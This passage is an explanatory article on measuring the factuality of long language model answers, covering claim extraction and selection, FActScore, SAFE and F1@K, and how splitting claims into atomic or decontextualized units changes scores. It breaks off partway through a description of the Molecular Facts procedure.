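# Choosing which claims to check when measuring the factuality of long language model answers

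## How a long answer is checked claim by claim

Factuality evaluation measures how much of what a language model writes is true. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to a request (the prompt). A grader can mark a one-word reply right or wrong by comparing it with the correct answer, but a biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. Most evaluators now break a long reply into short statements called claims, check each one against evidence, and report the share that pass. That share depends on which claims they check as well as on the model.

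Take this invented answer to a request for a short life of Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie, a remarkable scientist, was born in Warsaw in 1867. She discovered polonium and radium with her husband Pierre. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. She is probably the most inspiring figure in French science.

It contains one error. Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911.

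### Why one verdict is not enough

A grader who must call a whole answer true or false has to call it false if it contains any error, so an answer with one mistake gets the same grade as one that gets every date and place wrong. Grading each sentence only partly solves this, because a sentence can be right about one fact and wrong about another. In *FACTSCORE*, the paper that gave claim-by-claim checking its usual form, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Earlier researchers had either added a "partly supported" label, on which annotators may well disagree, or failed every text with any error, which gives zero both to an answer with two thirds of its claims supported and to one with a tenth supported.

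A single verdict on the whole answer is even harsher when the answer is long. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has no errors about 60% of the time, and an answer with 26 claims has none about 26% of the time, even though each claim is equally reliable in both.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the GPT-5 models, gives error rates by claim and by answer for prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The older model o3 made errors in 12.7% of its claims and GPT-4o in 12.9%, so o3 was very slightly ahead. But 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major false claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The claim figures also include minor errors, so the unit is not the only difference between the two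 measures. Someone about to act on a whole answer may reasonably care more about the answer figure, although it doesn't measure how much of the answer is correct.

### From text to score

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, call extracting and verifying claims the standard way to evaluate open-ended text. Another recent paper, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), uses the name "decompose-then-verify". Spelled out in full, the procedure has six steps:

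1. A program splits the answer into sentences. The Curie text has four.
2. A language model turns the sentences into a list of claims. This is *extraction*. Its main part is *decomposition*, the splitting of a sentence into smaller claims, and the usual aim is an *atomic claim*, one that carries a single piece of information. The sentence about polonium and radium yields two. Extraction often includes some rewriting as well, so that each result is a *standalone claim*, which a reader can understand and check without the rest of the answer: "she" becomes "Marie Curie".
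3. A *selector*, which may be a model, a rule or a person, decides which sentences or claims to check and count. This is *selection*. Many selectors drop whatever is not *verifiable*, meaning that no evidence could show it to be true or false. In the example that removes "remarkable" and the whole last sentence. Some selectors keep only *check-worthy* claims, those that are verifiable and also important enough by some stated standard.
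4. A search program looks for evidence on each selected claim, in Wikipedia or on the web.
5. A *verifier*, again a model or a person, judges each claim against that evidence. Here it finds 1911 and fails the claim about 1912.
6. A program combines the verdicts, usually into *factual precision*, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. The error rate is the remainder.

Few real systems keep all six steps separate. Fan and colleagues combine selection with extraction by prompting a model to extract only verifiable claims, and they calculate their error rate as a share of these "extracted and verifiable claims". For computer code, where citations are rare, they judge the answer as a whole. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) put selection before decomposition. A model first discards sentences with nothing verifiable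 in them and removes the unverifiable parts of mixed ones, then later prompts clarify and split what is left. *ElementCheck* (2026) compares four existing methods, including SAFE, which checks claims by web search. All four still extract claims and verify them against evidence, though one uses a single trained model to do both in roughly one pass.

Extraction, selection and verification are worth distinguishing even when one prompt does two of them, because each can fail separately. Metropolitansky and Larson test extracted claims for *entailment*, meaning that if the source text is true, the claim must be too, and for *coverage*, the extent to which the claims capture the text's verifiable content. An extractor fails on entailment if it writes "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in Physics", and on coverage if it omits her chemistry prize. Even when the extracted list is perfect, a selector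 can wrongly discard the date of the chemistry prize. The verifier cannot correct any of these errors because it receives only the claims that were extracted and selected.

### FActScore, the 2023 model for later work

The idea behind the atomic claim goes back to at least 2004, when Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* to assess summaries by the facts they convey. Their method also measured how important each fact was. Min and colleagues used a similar unit for FActScore but left out the importance weights.

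They chose biographies because their statements are specific and rarely a matter of opinion, and because Wikipedia covers people well. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine to a language model. InstructGPT then split every sentence into atomic claims. Human annotators revised its lists, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. People and the model thus often disagreed about where one claim ended and the next began. A second group of annotators marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. The work cost about $4 per biography.

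For an answer *y* with a list of claims *A<sub>y</sub>*, and a knowledge source *C*, the formula is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } A_y}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals. Each answer has equal weight, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. If one answer has 9 of 10 claims supported and another has 10 of 40, the score is 57.5%, whereas pooling all fifty claims would give 38%. The formula also measures support in a source, which is close to truth but not the same. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT made about little-known people and Wikipedia did not support, searched the wider web, and found support for three.

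The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim has the same weight. The last assumption matters most for choosing which claims to check, because it lets a trivial claim offset a serious one. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested it by having a model falsify the most important information in an answer while changing as little else as possible. For example, an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to was altered to begin with the Sioux instead of the Apache. On questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When the model deleted the key information instead, the score did not fall.

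In the main results, which are now dated, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also did markedly worse towards the end of a biography than at the start, so checking only the opening claims would have given higher scores.

The "irrelevant" label shows how much selection already mattered in this first study. Annotators did not check claims with that label against Wikipedia, yet the published scores can be reproduced only if they stay in the denominator. For PerplexityAI, 64.9% of all claims were supported and the system answered 90.7% of prompts; dividing the first figure by the second gives the reported 71.5%. Excluding the irrelevant claims would raise PerplexityAI's score to roughly 85% and ChatGPT's from 58% to about 65%, widening PerplexityAI's lead from 13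 points to about 21 with no change in any verdict. Either treatment is defensible. Some irrelevant claims elaborate on an earlier falsehood, and it seems fair to count those against the model, but PerplexityAI's were often copied from search results that had little to do with the person.

Min and colleagues also automated the procedure to avoid the cost of annotators. InstructGPT extracts the claims, a retriever fetches five Wikipedia passages for each, and a second model judges each claim true or false. The best variant for each of the three systems came within two percentage points of the human score, and Min and colleagues then used the automatic version to rate 6,500 biographies. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, later rebuilt it with openly available models as extractor and verifier. GPT-4 scored 50.1% in this version, down from 73.1% in the original ChatGPT-based setup,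 but the ranking of the ten models they compared did not change. A FActScore therefore means rather little unless the extractor and verifier are reported with it, while comparisons within one setup look much safer.

Factual precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Measuring *factual recall*, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain, requires a separate list of those facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession. They advise reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer next to the score, which is sensible because GPT-4 averaged 61 claims per biography and the smaller model Alpaca 7B about 17. *Beyond Precision* (2026) still uses the 183 biography subjects but also measures recall, taking the importance of facts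 into account.

OpenAI also reuses FActScore prompts. Its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 1.0% of claims were false for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the shares are 3.7% and 24.2%. Models have clearly improved since 2023, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because OpenAI's extractor lists only claims relevant to the prompt and its verifier checks them against the web, while Min and colleagues used Wikipedia. Errors are still common on harder questions. Fan and colleagues measured a rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search.

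### Three scores for the Curie answer

A straightforward extraction from the Curie text gives six claims: her birthplace, her birth year, the discovery of polonium, the discovery of radium, the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1912. The first five are true. Another extractor might add four easy claims: that she was a scientist, that Pierre was her husband, that she won a Nobel Prize in Physics, and that she won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A selector might keep only three of the original six, such as the birthplace, the birth year and the discovery of polonium.

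| Claims checked | Supported | Factual precision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six claims | 5 of 6 | 83% | 17% |
| The six and the four easy ones | 9 of 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Three true claims only | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0% |

Every row uses the same text and the same verifier, which makes no mistakes. The second score is higher because the list of claims is padded. With one error among *n* claims, the error rate is 1/*n*, so each additional true claim lowers it, however little that claim adds. The oddest addition, "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry", is the false claim without its date, so the answer gets credit for the true part of its only mistake.

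Even an unbiased selector can produce the 100% score, because three claims drawn at random from the six would miss the false one half the time. The other half of the time the score would be 2 of 3, or 67%, so the average over many draws would be 83%, the same as the score for all six claims. Averaging does not correct the error when a selector prefers famous facts or facts from the top of the answer.

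Checking the quality of extraction does not settle the matter either. Two researchers read 410 claims extracted from 15 answers for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. But every claim in all three Curie lists is faithful too, so a check for faithfulness would not distinguish between the lists. The researchers also looked for missing claims. A similar search would find claims missing from the list of three but nothing wrong with the list of ten.

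## Extracting every claim, and how finely to split

The most direct way to choose claims is to check all of them, so that no selector can skip an awkward one. But the extractor still has to split the answer into claims, and the Curie lists show that how finely it does so can by itself change the score.

### SAFE and LongFact

Wei, Yang and colleagues took the exhaustive approach in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024). Their evaluator, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), extends FActScore's procedure from Wikipedia to the whole web. They also published LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, some about concepts and some about particular objects. They tested models on the object prompts and added a request for as many details and examples as possible. SAFE handles an answer in five steps:

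1. *Splitting.* A language model splits each sentence into claims. The prompt is FActScore's with a short task description on top, as Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE*.
2. *Rewriting.* The model rewrites each claim to replace vague references, because a web search for "she" finds nothing useful. FActScore could do without this step because it compared every claim with one known Wikipedia article.
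3. *Relevance check.* The model looks at each claim again and drops those that have no bearing on the prompt.
4. *Search.* The model writes a Google query for the claim, receives the results and refines the query. It does this five times and keeps the top three results each time.
5. *Verdict.* The model judges whether the collected results support the claim.

The relevance check is the only step that selects among claims, and it seems to do more harm than good. When Song and colleagues ran the pipeline on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims. Of those removed, 58% were relevant, including the construction date of a Sicilian castle in an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles. The rest were tautologies or non-claims, which the extractor should not have produced.

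SAFE's verdicts are fairly accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators with free use of the internet judge 786 claims from biographies, and took the majority vote as the truth. SAFE agreed with the vote on 84.5% of the claims. FActScore agreed on 70.0%, mainly because it checks only a single Wikipedia page. The paper's own method, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one web search for whatever Wikipedia doesn't support, agreed on 89.3%, so SAFE's five searches are probably more than the task needs. *FactAlign* (2024) also suggests this, since it used a Wikipedia retriever in place of Google and its counts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

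This kind of agreement tests only the last two steps. The annotators judged claims that a model had already extracted, so a list full of trivial claims would produce just as much agreement, and perhaps more, since trivial claims are easy to judge. Song and colleagues add that Wei and colleagues validated SAFE only on biographies, although LongFact covers many other subjects.

### F1@K

Precision alone favours short answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were supported, and at 500 words the figure was 90.5%. A model could therefore raise its score by writing less. Wei and colleagues' remedy was F1@K, which combines precision with a rough measure of how much the answer says. For an answer with a list of claims *C*, of which *S* are supported,

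$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is zero if *S* is zero. *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values, so an answer needs both to do well.

With *K* = 10, the three lists for the Curie answer give these scores:

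| Claims checked | Supported | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three true claims only | 3 | 100% | 30% | 46.2% |
| The six claims | 5 | 83.3% | 50% | 62.5% |
| The six and the four easy ones | 9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The list of three no longer scores highest, which is an improvement, but padding now raises the score far more than before. The four easy claims raised precision by less than 7 points, but they raise F1@10 by more than 27 because each also counts towards recall.

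The term "recall" is also somewhat misleading here. Any ten supported claims give full recall, whether or not they are the ten a reader needed, so the measure is one of quantity. The choice of *K* determines how much quantity affects the score. *FactAlign* uses *K* = 100, at which the list of six would score about 9% and the padded list about 16%. Song and colleagues instead set *K* to the median number of claims extracted from all models' answers in the same domain. That seems better for anyone who may change extractors, because a finer splitter then raises *K* along with *S*.

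### Why "atomic" has no natural end point

An atomic claim is supposed to carry one piece of information, but this definition doesn't settle where to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson show this with the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". An obvious split gives one claim for each state. But the sentence also implies that at least one state has banned plastic bags, that California has implemented a ban of some kind, and that California exists. Each of these contains less information than the claim it came from, and the definition doesn't rule it out.

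If New York had never passed such a ban, the two-claim list would score 50%. Adding the claims that at least one state has a plastic bag ban, that California has implemented a ban, that California exists and that New York exists would raise the score to 5 of 6, or 83%. If one claim entails another, the second is true whenever the first is, and can be true even when the first is false. Further splitting therefore produces weaker claims that are more likely to be true, and even a perfect verifier will pass a growing share of them.

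Real extractors do split sentences this finely. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned one sentence into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Another extracted claim they found was "3.2 is a number".

People stop splitting a sentence at a sensible point, but not always where a model does. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators and ChatGPT independently split 277 sentences into claims. Their counts differed for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those. When the counts matched, the wording was nearly the same, so the disagreement is mostly about when to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson left atomicity out of their criteria for a good extractor, partly because splitting has no end point and partly because earlier studies had not found that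 finer claims reliably improve fact-checking.

### The same biographies split seven ways

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the splitting method matters in practice by running FActScore on the same biographies and changing only the method of decomposition. They used the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of twelve language models.

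Three methods used existing prompts: FActScore's, one from the WiCE dataset of Wikipedia sentences, and one by Chen and colleagues that tells the model to split as much as possible. A fourth used a prompt that included a grammatical analysis of the sentence along with its text. A fifth used PredPatt, which extracts predicates and their arguments from a parse of the sentence, and used a language model only to turn the resulting fragments into fluent English.

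The sixth was the researchers' own attempt to give "atomic" a principled meaning. Bertrand Russell held that an atomic fact consists of an individual having a property, or of individuals standing in a relation. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of sentence meaning that builds on Donald Davidson's work, treats events as individuals too, so a sentence about an action splits into small statements about the event. For example, "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" becomes four claims, of which only the last is false: there was a winning, Curie did it, the prize was the chemistry prize, and it happened in 1912. Wanner and colleagues split 21 example sentences by hand along these lines and put them in the prompt.

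The table gives averages over the twelve models. "Faithful" is the share of claims that a language model judged the original sentence to support. The seventh row shows results for the FActScore prompt with fewer worked examples.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Faithful | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian/neo-Davidsonian prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Chen prompt | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
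| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt (parser) | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 96.5% | 35.3% |

The score thus varied by 11 points for identical text. Most of that range comes from the parser, which produced nonsensical claims such as "Rights are civil" from "civil rights" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's degrees. Without the parser, the range is 2.3 points, even though the finest splitter produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest. For this sort of text, invented claims affected the score much more than claim size did.

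Some models' scores varied more between splitters than the average did. GPT-4 scored 55.9% with the FActScore prompt, 51.1% with the Russellian one and 35.6% with the parser. It ranked third of the twelve models under the parser, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B, but first under every other splitter. Claims the parser invented probably explain part of this. About 17% of its claims from GPT-4's biographies failed the faithfulness test, against 6% for Alpaca 65B, and the formula attributes them all to the model that wrote the text.

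The finest splitter did not give the highest score, even though weaker claims should pass more often. The argument about plastic bags assumes a perfect verifier, but FActScore's verifier has to find support in a few retrieved passages, and some tiny claims may be too obvious for any passage to state.

Wanner and colleagues still prefer the Russellian prompt because it does best on DecompScore, their measure of decomposition quality, which is the average number of claims per text that the source sentence supports. The Russellian prompt scored 42.3, FActScore's 31.7 and WiCE's 20.0. DecompScore catches omissions and inventions, but it rests on the assumption that a larger number of faithful claims is better. Adding a trivial claim such as "California exists" would probably raise the score. Core, a filter for repeated and trivial claims, addresses that problem. Even the Russellian prompt did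 not split claims as finely as possible. For a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, no method split the date into day, month and year, and none produced the plain claim that he had died.

Two practical findings seem more useful than the ranking. The first is that the worked examples in a prompt shape the claims more than the instruction does. The FActScore and Chen prompts share their examples but have different instructions, and they gave identical lists of claims for the sentence about Nash. Changing the number of examples made little difference. The second is that it helps to check each claim against its source sentence and drop the claims that the sentence doesn't support, which takes little compute. This raised the FActScore in 80 of 84 combinations of model and splitter, and it keeps an evaluator from blaming a model for most of what the extractor made up.

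### When splitting helps the verifier

Besides locating errors, splitting is supposed to make the verifier's job easier, because a short claim is simpler to judge than a paragraph. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by asking for one verdict on a whole text, with and without splitting it first. When they split a text, they searched for evidence on each claim, scored it from 0 to 1, and called the text supported if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5.

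The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for fact-checking. WiCE consists of single sentences from Wikipedia, and FELM consists of short ChatGPT answers. VeriScore's splitter extracts only verifiable claims.

| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore splitter | WiCE splitter | FActScore splitter |
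|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak verifiers and long inputs but hurts strong verifiers and short inputs. This pattern is plausible, but the gains are only around 2 points, while the losses reach 9. Their evidence for long inputs comes largely from another measure, F1, which rose from 48.1 to 67.5 for MiniCheck on FELM with the FActScore splitter. Balanced accuracy fell slightly in the same run, so splitting may mostly have changed how often the verifier gave each label.

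They explain the pattern with a simple model. Let *A*(*k*) be the verifier's accuracy on an input of complexity *k*, let *e* be the chance that one search brings back misleading evidence, and let *E* be the combined noise from splitting and from many searches. Splitting an input of complexity *k<sub>o</sub>* into claims of complexity *k<sub>d</sub>* pays when

$$A(k_d)(1 - E) > A(k_o)(1 - e)$$

If *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%, both invented values, a weak verifier that is right on 60% of whole inputs and 80% of simple claims rises from 57% to 68%. A strong verifier that is right on 85% and 90% falls from 81% to 77%, because simpler claims help it less and the noise is the same.

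To test the trade-off, Hu and colleagues joined one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers into a text and had GPT-4o split it into a set number of claims. For a single sentence, F1 fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Results were best with no more claims than sentences, a far coarser split than FActScore and the methods that follow it use.

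Some of the noise comes from the splitter itself. Hu and colleagues read cases in which the verifier was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting, and sorted the errors into four types:

- *Omission of context*: a claim lacks a key detail, or a causal or contrasting link between two statements disappears.
- *Ambiguity*: a claim contains an unclear pronoun, an incomplete name or a phrase such as "this event".
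- *Over-decomposition*: the list repeats itself or explains the obvious.
- *Alteration of meaning*: a claim adds to the original or contradicts it.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for these errors in a larger set. FActScore's splitter mostly over-decomposed, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. When the researchers gave the splitter the diagnosis and had it try again, FActScore's accuracy on FELM with GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, only slightly above the 65.3% achieved without splitting.

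Other studies also found that splitting does not reliably improve verdicts. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, splitting sentences into two to four claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checkers. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that, for splitting to help, each claim needs its own evidence. When the verifier was given the same evidence for every claim, splitting did not help on two of the datasets and could make verdicts worse. SAFE meets this condition in principle, since it searches for each claim separately.

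All this counts less against splitting a long answer to score it than it may seem. If a text passes only when every claim passes, one verifier error can fail a true text. Factual precision averages the verdicts on the claims, so a verifier that wrongly fails 5% of true claims lowers a true text's score by only about 5 points. The harmonic mean that Hu and colleagues used is somewhere between the two in its sensitivity to verifier errors. Their error types also apply to factual precision, but the size of the losses would probably be different.

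### Training a splitter to suit the verifier

If the right claim size depends on the verifier, a splitter could learn that size. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information in it. Claims with one, two and four pieces therefore have atomicities of 0, 1 and 2. A piece is "a single nontrivial fact", so where to stop splitting still depends on what counts as nontrivial.

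They built test claims of known size, or atomicity, from the human-checked claims in the FActScore data, which come from biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. Repeatedly merging claims in pairs produced sizes up to atomicity 4, and splitting the original claims once more produced partly trivial claims, labelled −1. Each verifier was most confident at a different size. Llama 3 8B with retrieved evidence peaked at atomicity 0, and a smaller T5 model trained for fact-checking peaked at 2.

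Their method, *dynamic decomposition*, trains a small network to decide whether to split a given claim in two or leave it alone. A large language model does the actual splitting, and neither it nor the verifier changes. The network learns by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes choices more likely when they earn a higher numerical reward. The reward here is the change in the verifier's confidence:

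$$r = \text{average confidence in the new claims} - \text{confidence in the unsplit claim}$$

where confidence is the gap between the probabilities that the verifier gives to "true" and "false". If these are 0.6 and 0.4 for the unsplit claim, its confidence is 0.2. If the two halves get 0.9 against 0.1 and 0.3 against 0.7, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, and the split earns 0.4.

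This reward needs no correct answers, so training takes fewer resources. Lu and colleagues justify it by citing a strong correlation of 0.88 between confidence and accuracy. But a verifier can be confidently wrong, as the results show. On claims of atomicity 1 and 2, dynamic decomposition raised confidence by an average of 0.07 over four fixed prompts. Accuracy rose by 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, for PerplexityAI's claims only. For ChatGPT's claims, dynamic decomposition had the lowest accuracy of all the methods in five of six settings. In one of those settings, its accuracy was 0.51, while every alternative reached at least 0.80. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a verifier too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims.

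*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains the splitter, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and uses a reward that is harder to earn through confidence alone. For each sentence, the model finds the verifiable part, makes it standalone, notes relations such as cause or contrast, and then writes the claims. It first learned from 13,700 examples written by a much larger Llama model, then through reinforcement learning on 2,300 texts with known labels from Lu and colleagues' data. For each text, the training program samples several splits and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward.

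The reward is the sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1. One is for correct formatting. One comes from a checklist that another language model applies to every claim: is it verifiable, relevant, complete with its qualifiers, explicit about whom it concerns, and free of additions? The third comes from the verifier and equals

$$1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the claims, and $\ell$ is 1 if the text is really supported and 0 if it isn't. Two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.6. The split then earns 0.84 if the text is true and 0.64 if it is false, so confidence pays only when it points the right way.

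The trained model reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts) of 71.8, averaged over six test settings. The same model with the same prompt but no training scored 69.2, the VeriScore prompt 69.8 and the FActScore prompt 65.5. The trained model produced about 8 claims per input, compared with 23 for FActScore. The gains were modest, and on FELM the untrained model did slightly better. Dynamic decomposition, which is also a trained method, scored 65.9, but it was tested with a different verifier, so the two methods' scores aren't directly comparable.

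Two side experiments are more informative about claim size than the headline result. In one, the researchers trained the untrained model with only the verifier and formatting rewards, without the checklist or the initial examples. On PerplexityAI's sentences, this training reduced the number of claims per input from 2.0 to 1.5 and raised F1 from 67.5 to 72.7. On FELM, which the model had not trained on, F1 fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Training mainly on the verifier's verdicts taught the model to split less, in a way that did not generalize to new text.

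Coarse claims can hide errors, because a search for a whole paragraph is unlikely to find the document that contradicts one of its details. The effect is clearest on the long Bing Chat answers. Dynamic decomposition, which produced fewer than two claims per answer, correctly labelled 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The newer method correctly labelled 61% of the supported answers and 50% of the unsupported ones.

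Both methods make the list of claims depend on the verifier, which complicates comparisons between language models. Changing the verifier would change the claim size, and therefore the denominator for precision and the count for F1@K. *CREDENCE* (2026) controls over-splitting with explicit semantic limits instead of a learned policy.

### The case for checking everything

The best argument for extracting every claim is that it leaves less room for bias. Someone who chooses which claims count can, knowingly or not, choose the ones a favoured model gets right. A fixed instruction to extract everything limits that choice, and anyone can rerun it. Extracting every claim also shows where the errors are. An editor correcting the Curie answer needs to know that the date of the chemistry prize is wrong, and a verdict on the whole paragraph would help little.

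Extractors that aim to capture every claim still miss some and add others that the source doesn't support. Metropolitansky and Larson compared SAFE's extractor with their own, Claimify, which discards unverifiable content first. SAFE's produced 22,786 claims and Claimify 12,406, yet they captured almost the same share of the verifiable information, 87.4% and 87.6%. Some of the extra claims came from text with nothing to check, as SAFE's extractor drew at least one claim from more than 93% of the sentences that annotators had marked as containing no factual claim. The source also did not entail 3.4% of SAFE's claims, or roughly 770, compared with 1.0% of Claimify's. Claimify's own developers made the comparison, but the gap in the number of claims is too large for that to explain.

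Some statements also can't be split without losing the connection that makes them worth checking. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Each additional claim also adds time and cost, since SAFE runs five searches per claim; Zhao and colleagues measured about 28 minutes and $0.49 per answer.

Surplus claims are a problem because they can push the score either way. Suppose an answer contains 40 verifiable claims, 4 of them false, so the error rate is 10%. Adding 20 trivial truths lowers it to 4 in 60, or 6.7%. Adding instead 20 opinions that no search can support, and which the verifier therefore marks as errors, raises it to 24 in 60, or 40%. Adding both gives 24 in 80, or 30%. The surplus claims will be mostly trivial truths in a biography and mostly opinions in an advice column, so exhaustive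 extraction is easiest to defend for dense factual text, with one fixed splitter and a filter for invented claims.

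## Making each claim understandable on its own

The verifier receives only the extracted claim, so if the extractor omits something needed to interpret it, the verifier checks a different statement from the one in the answer. The usual remedy is to rewrite each extracted claim so that it can be understood on its own. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defined this task for single sentences and required the rewrite to preserve the meaning.

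### What a claim loses when it leaves its sentence

These invented examples show common losses:

| What goes missing | In the answer | Bare claim |
|---|---|---|
| The person behind a pronoun | She discovered polonium. | She discovered polonium. |
| Date | In 1903 Curie had one Nobel Prize. | Curie had one Nobel Prize. |
| Condition | The drug is safe for adults who take it with food. | The drug is safe. |
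| Attribution | The maker says the battery lasts 20 hours. | The battery lasts 20 hours. |
| Hedge | The painting may be a Vermeer. | The painting is a Vermeer. |

An unexplained "she" is easy to spot, but the other claims taken out of context look complete, so a verifier will judge them as written. It will reject the claim that Curie had won only one Nobel Prize, even though the original answer referred to 1903, when this was true.

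Adding context to a claim can also distort the score. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses a short text that places France in Europe and gives its population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. The bare claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" looks false if the verifier's source counts the overseas departments. Including the year and the exclusion avoids this, but the claim then contains three pieces of information. If the answer had the year wrong, the whole claim would fail and the text would score 1 of 2, although three of its four pieces of information were right.

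A claim can seem complete even when it lacks important context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulation of AI or health care, and the verifier will then reject a claim that was true in the context of the podcast. They therefore test for missing context by checking whether adding it changes the verdict.

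### Molecular Facts

A claim needs enough context to identify its subject, but not so much that few documents can support it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" doesn't help much, because evidence about another woman with that name can support the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is specific enough. Adding her birth date and club would be too much, since few documents about her mention both.

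Gunjal and Durrett turn this into two criteria:

- *Decontextuality*: read alone, the claim must be true under exactly the conditions that would make it true in the answer. It has to identify the right people, events and circumstances.
- *Minimality*: among the rewrites that achieve this, the best is the one that the most documents support.

If *M* is the set of rewrites that meet the first criterion and *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support rewrite *m*, the choice is

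$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

By this rule "the rugby player Jason Martin" is better than "Jason Martin, who used to play for the North Queensland Cowboys". A claim that meets both criteria is "molecular", somewhat larger than an atomic one. The formula is an ideal, as the actual procedure doesn't count documents. It has two stages, both run by GPT-4 Turbo:

1. The model identifies the claim's main subject and uses its "world knowledge" to list others with the same name. It then names the kind of detail that would separate them, such as occupation or birth year, or answers that there is no ambiguity.
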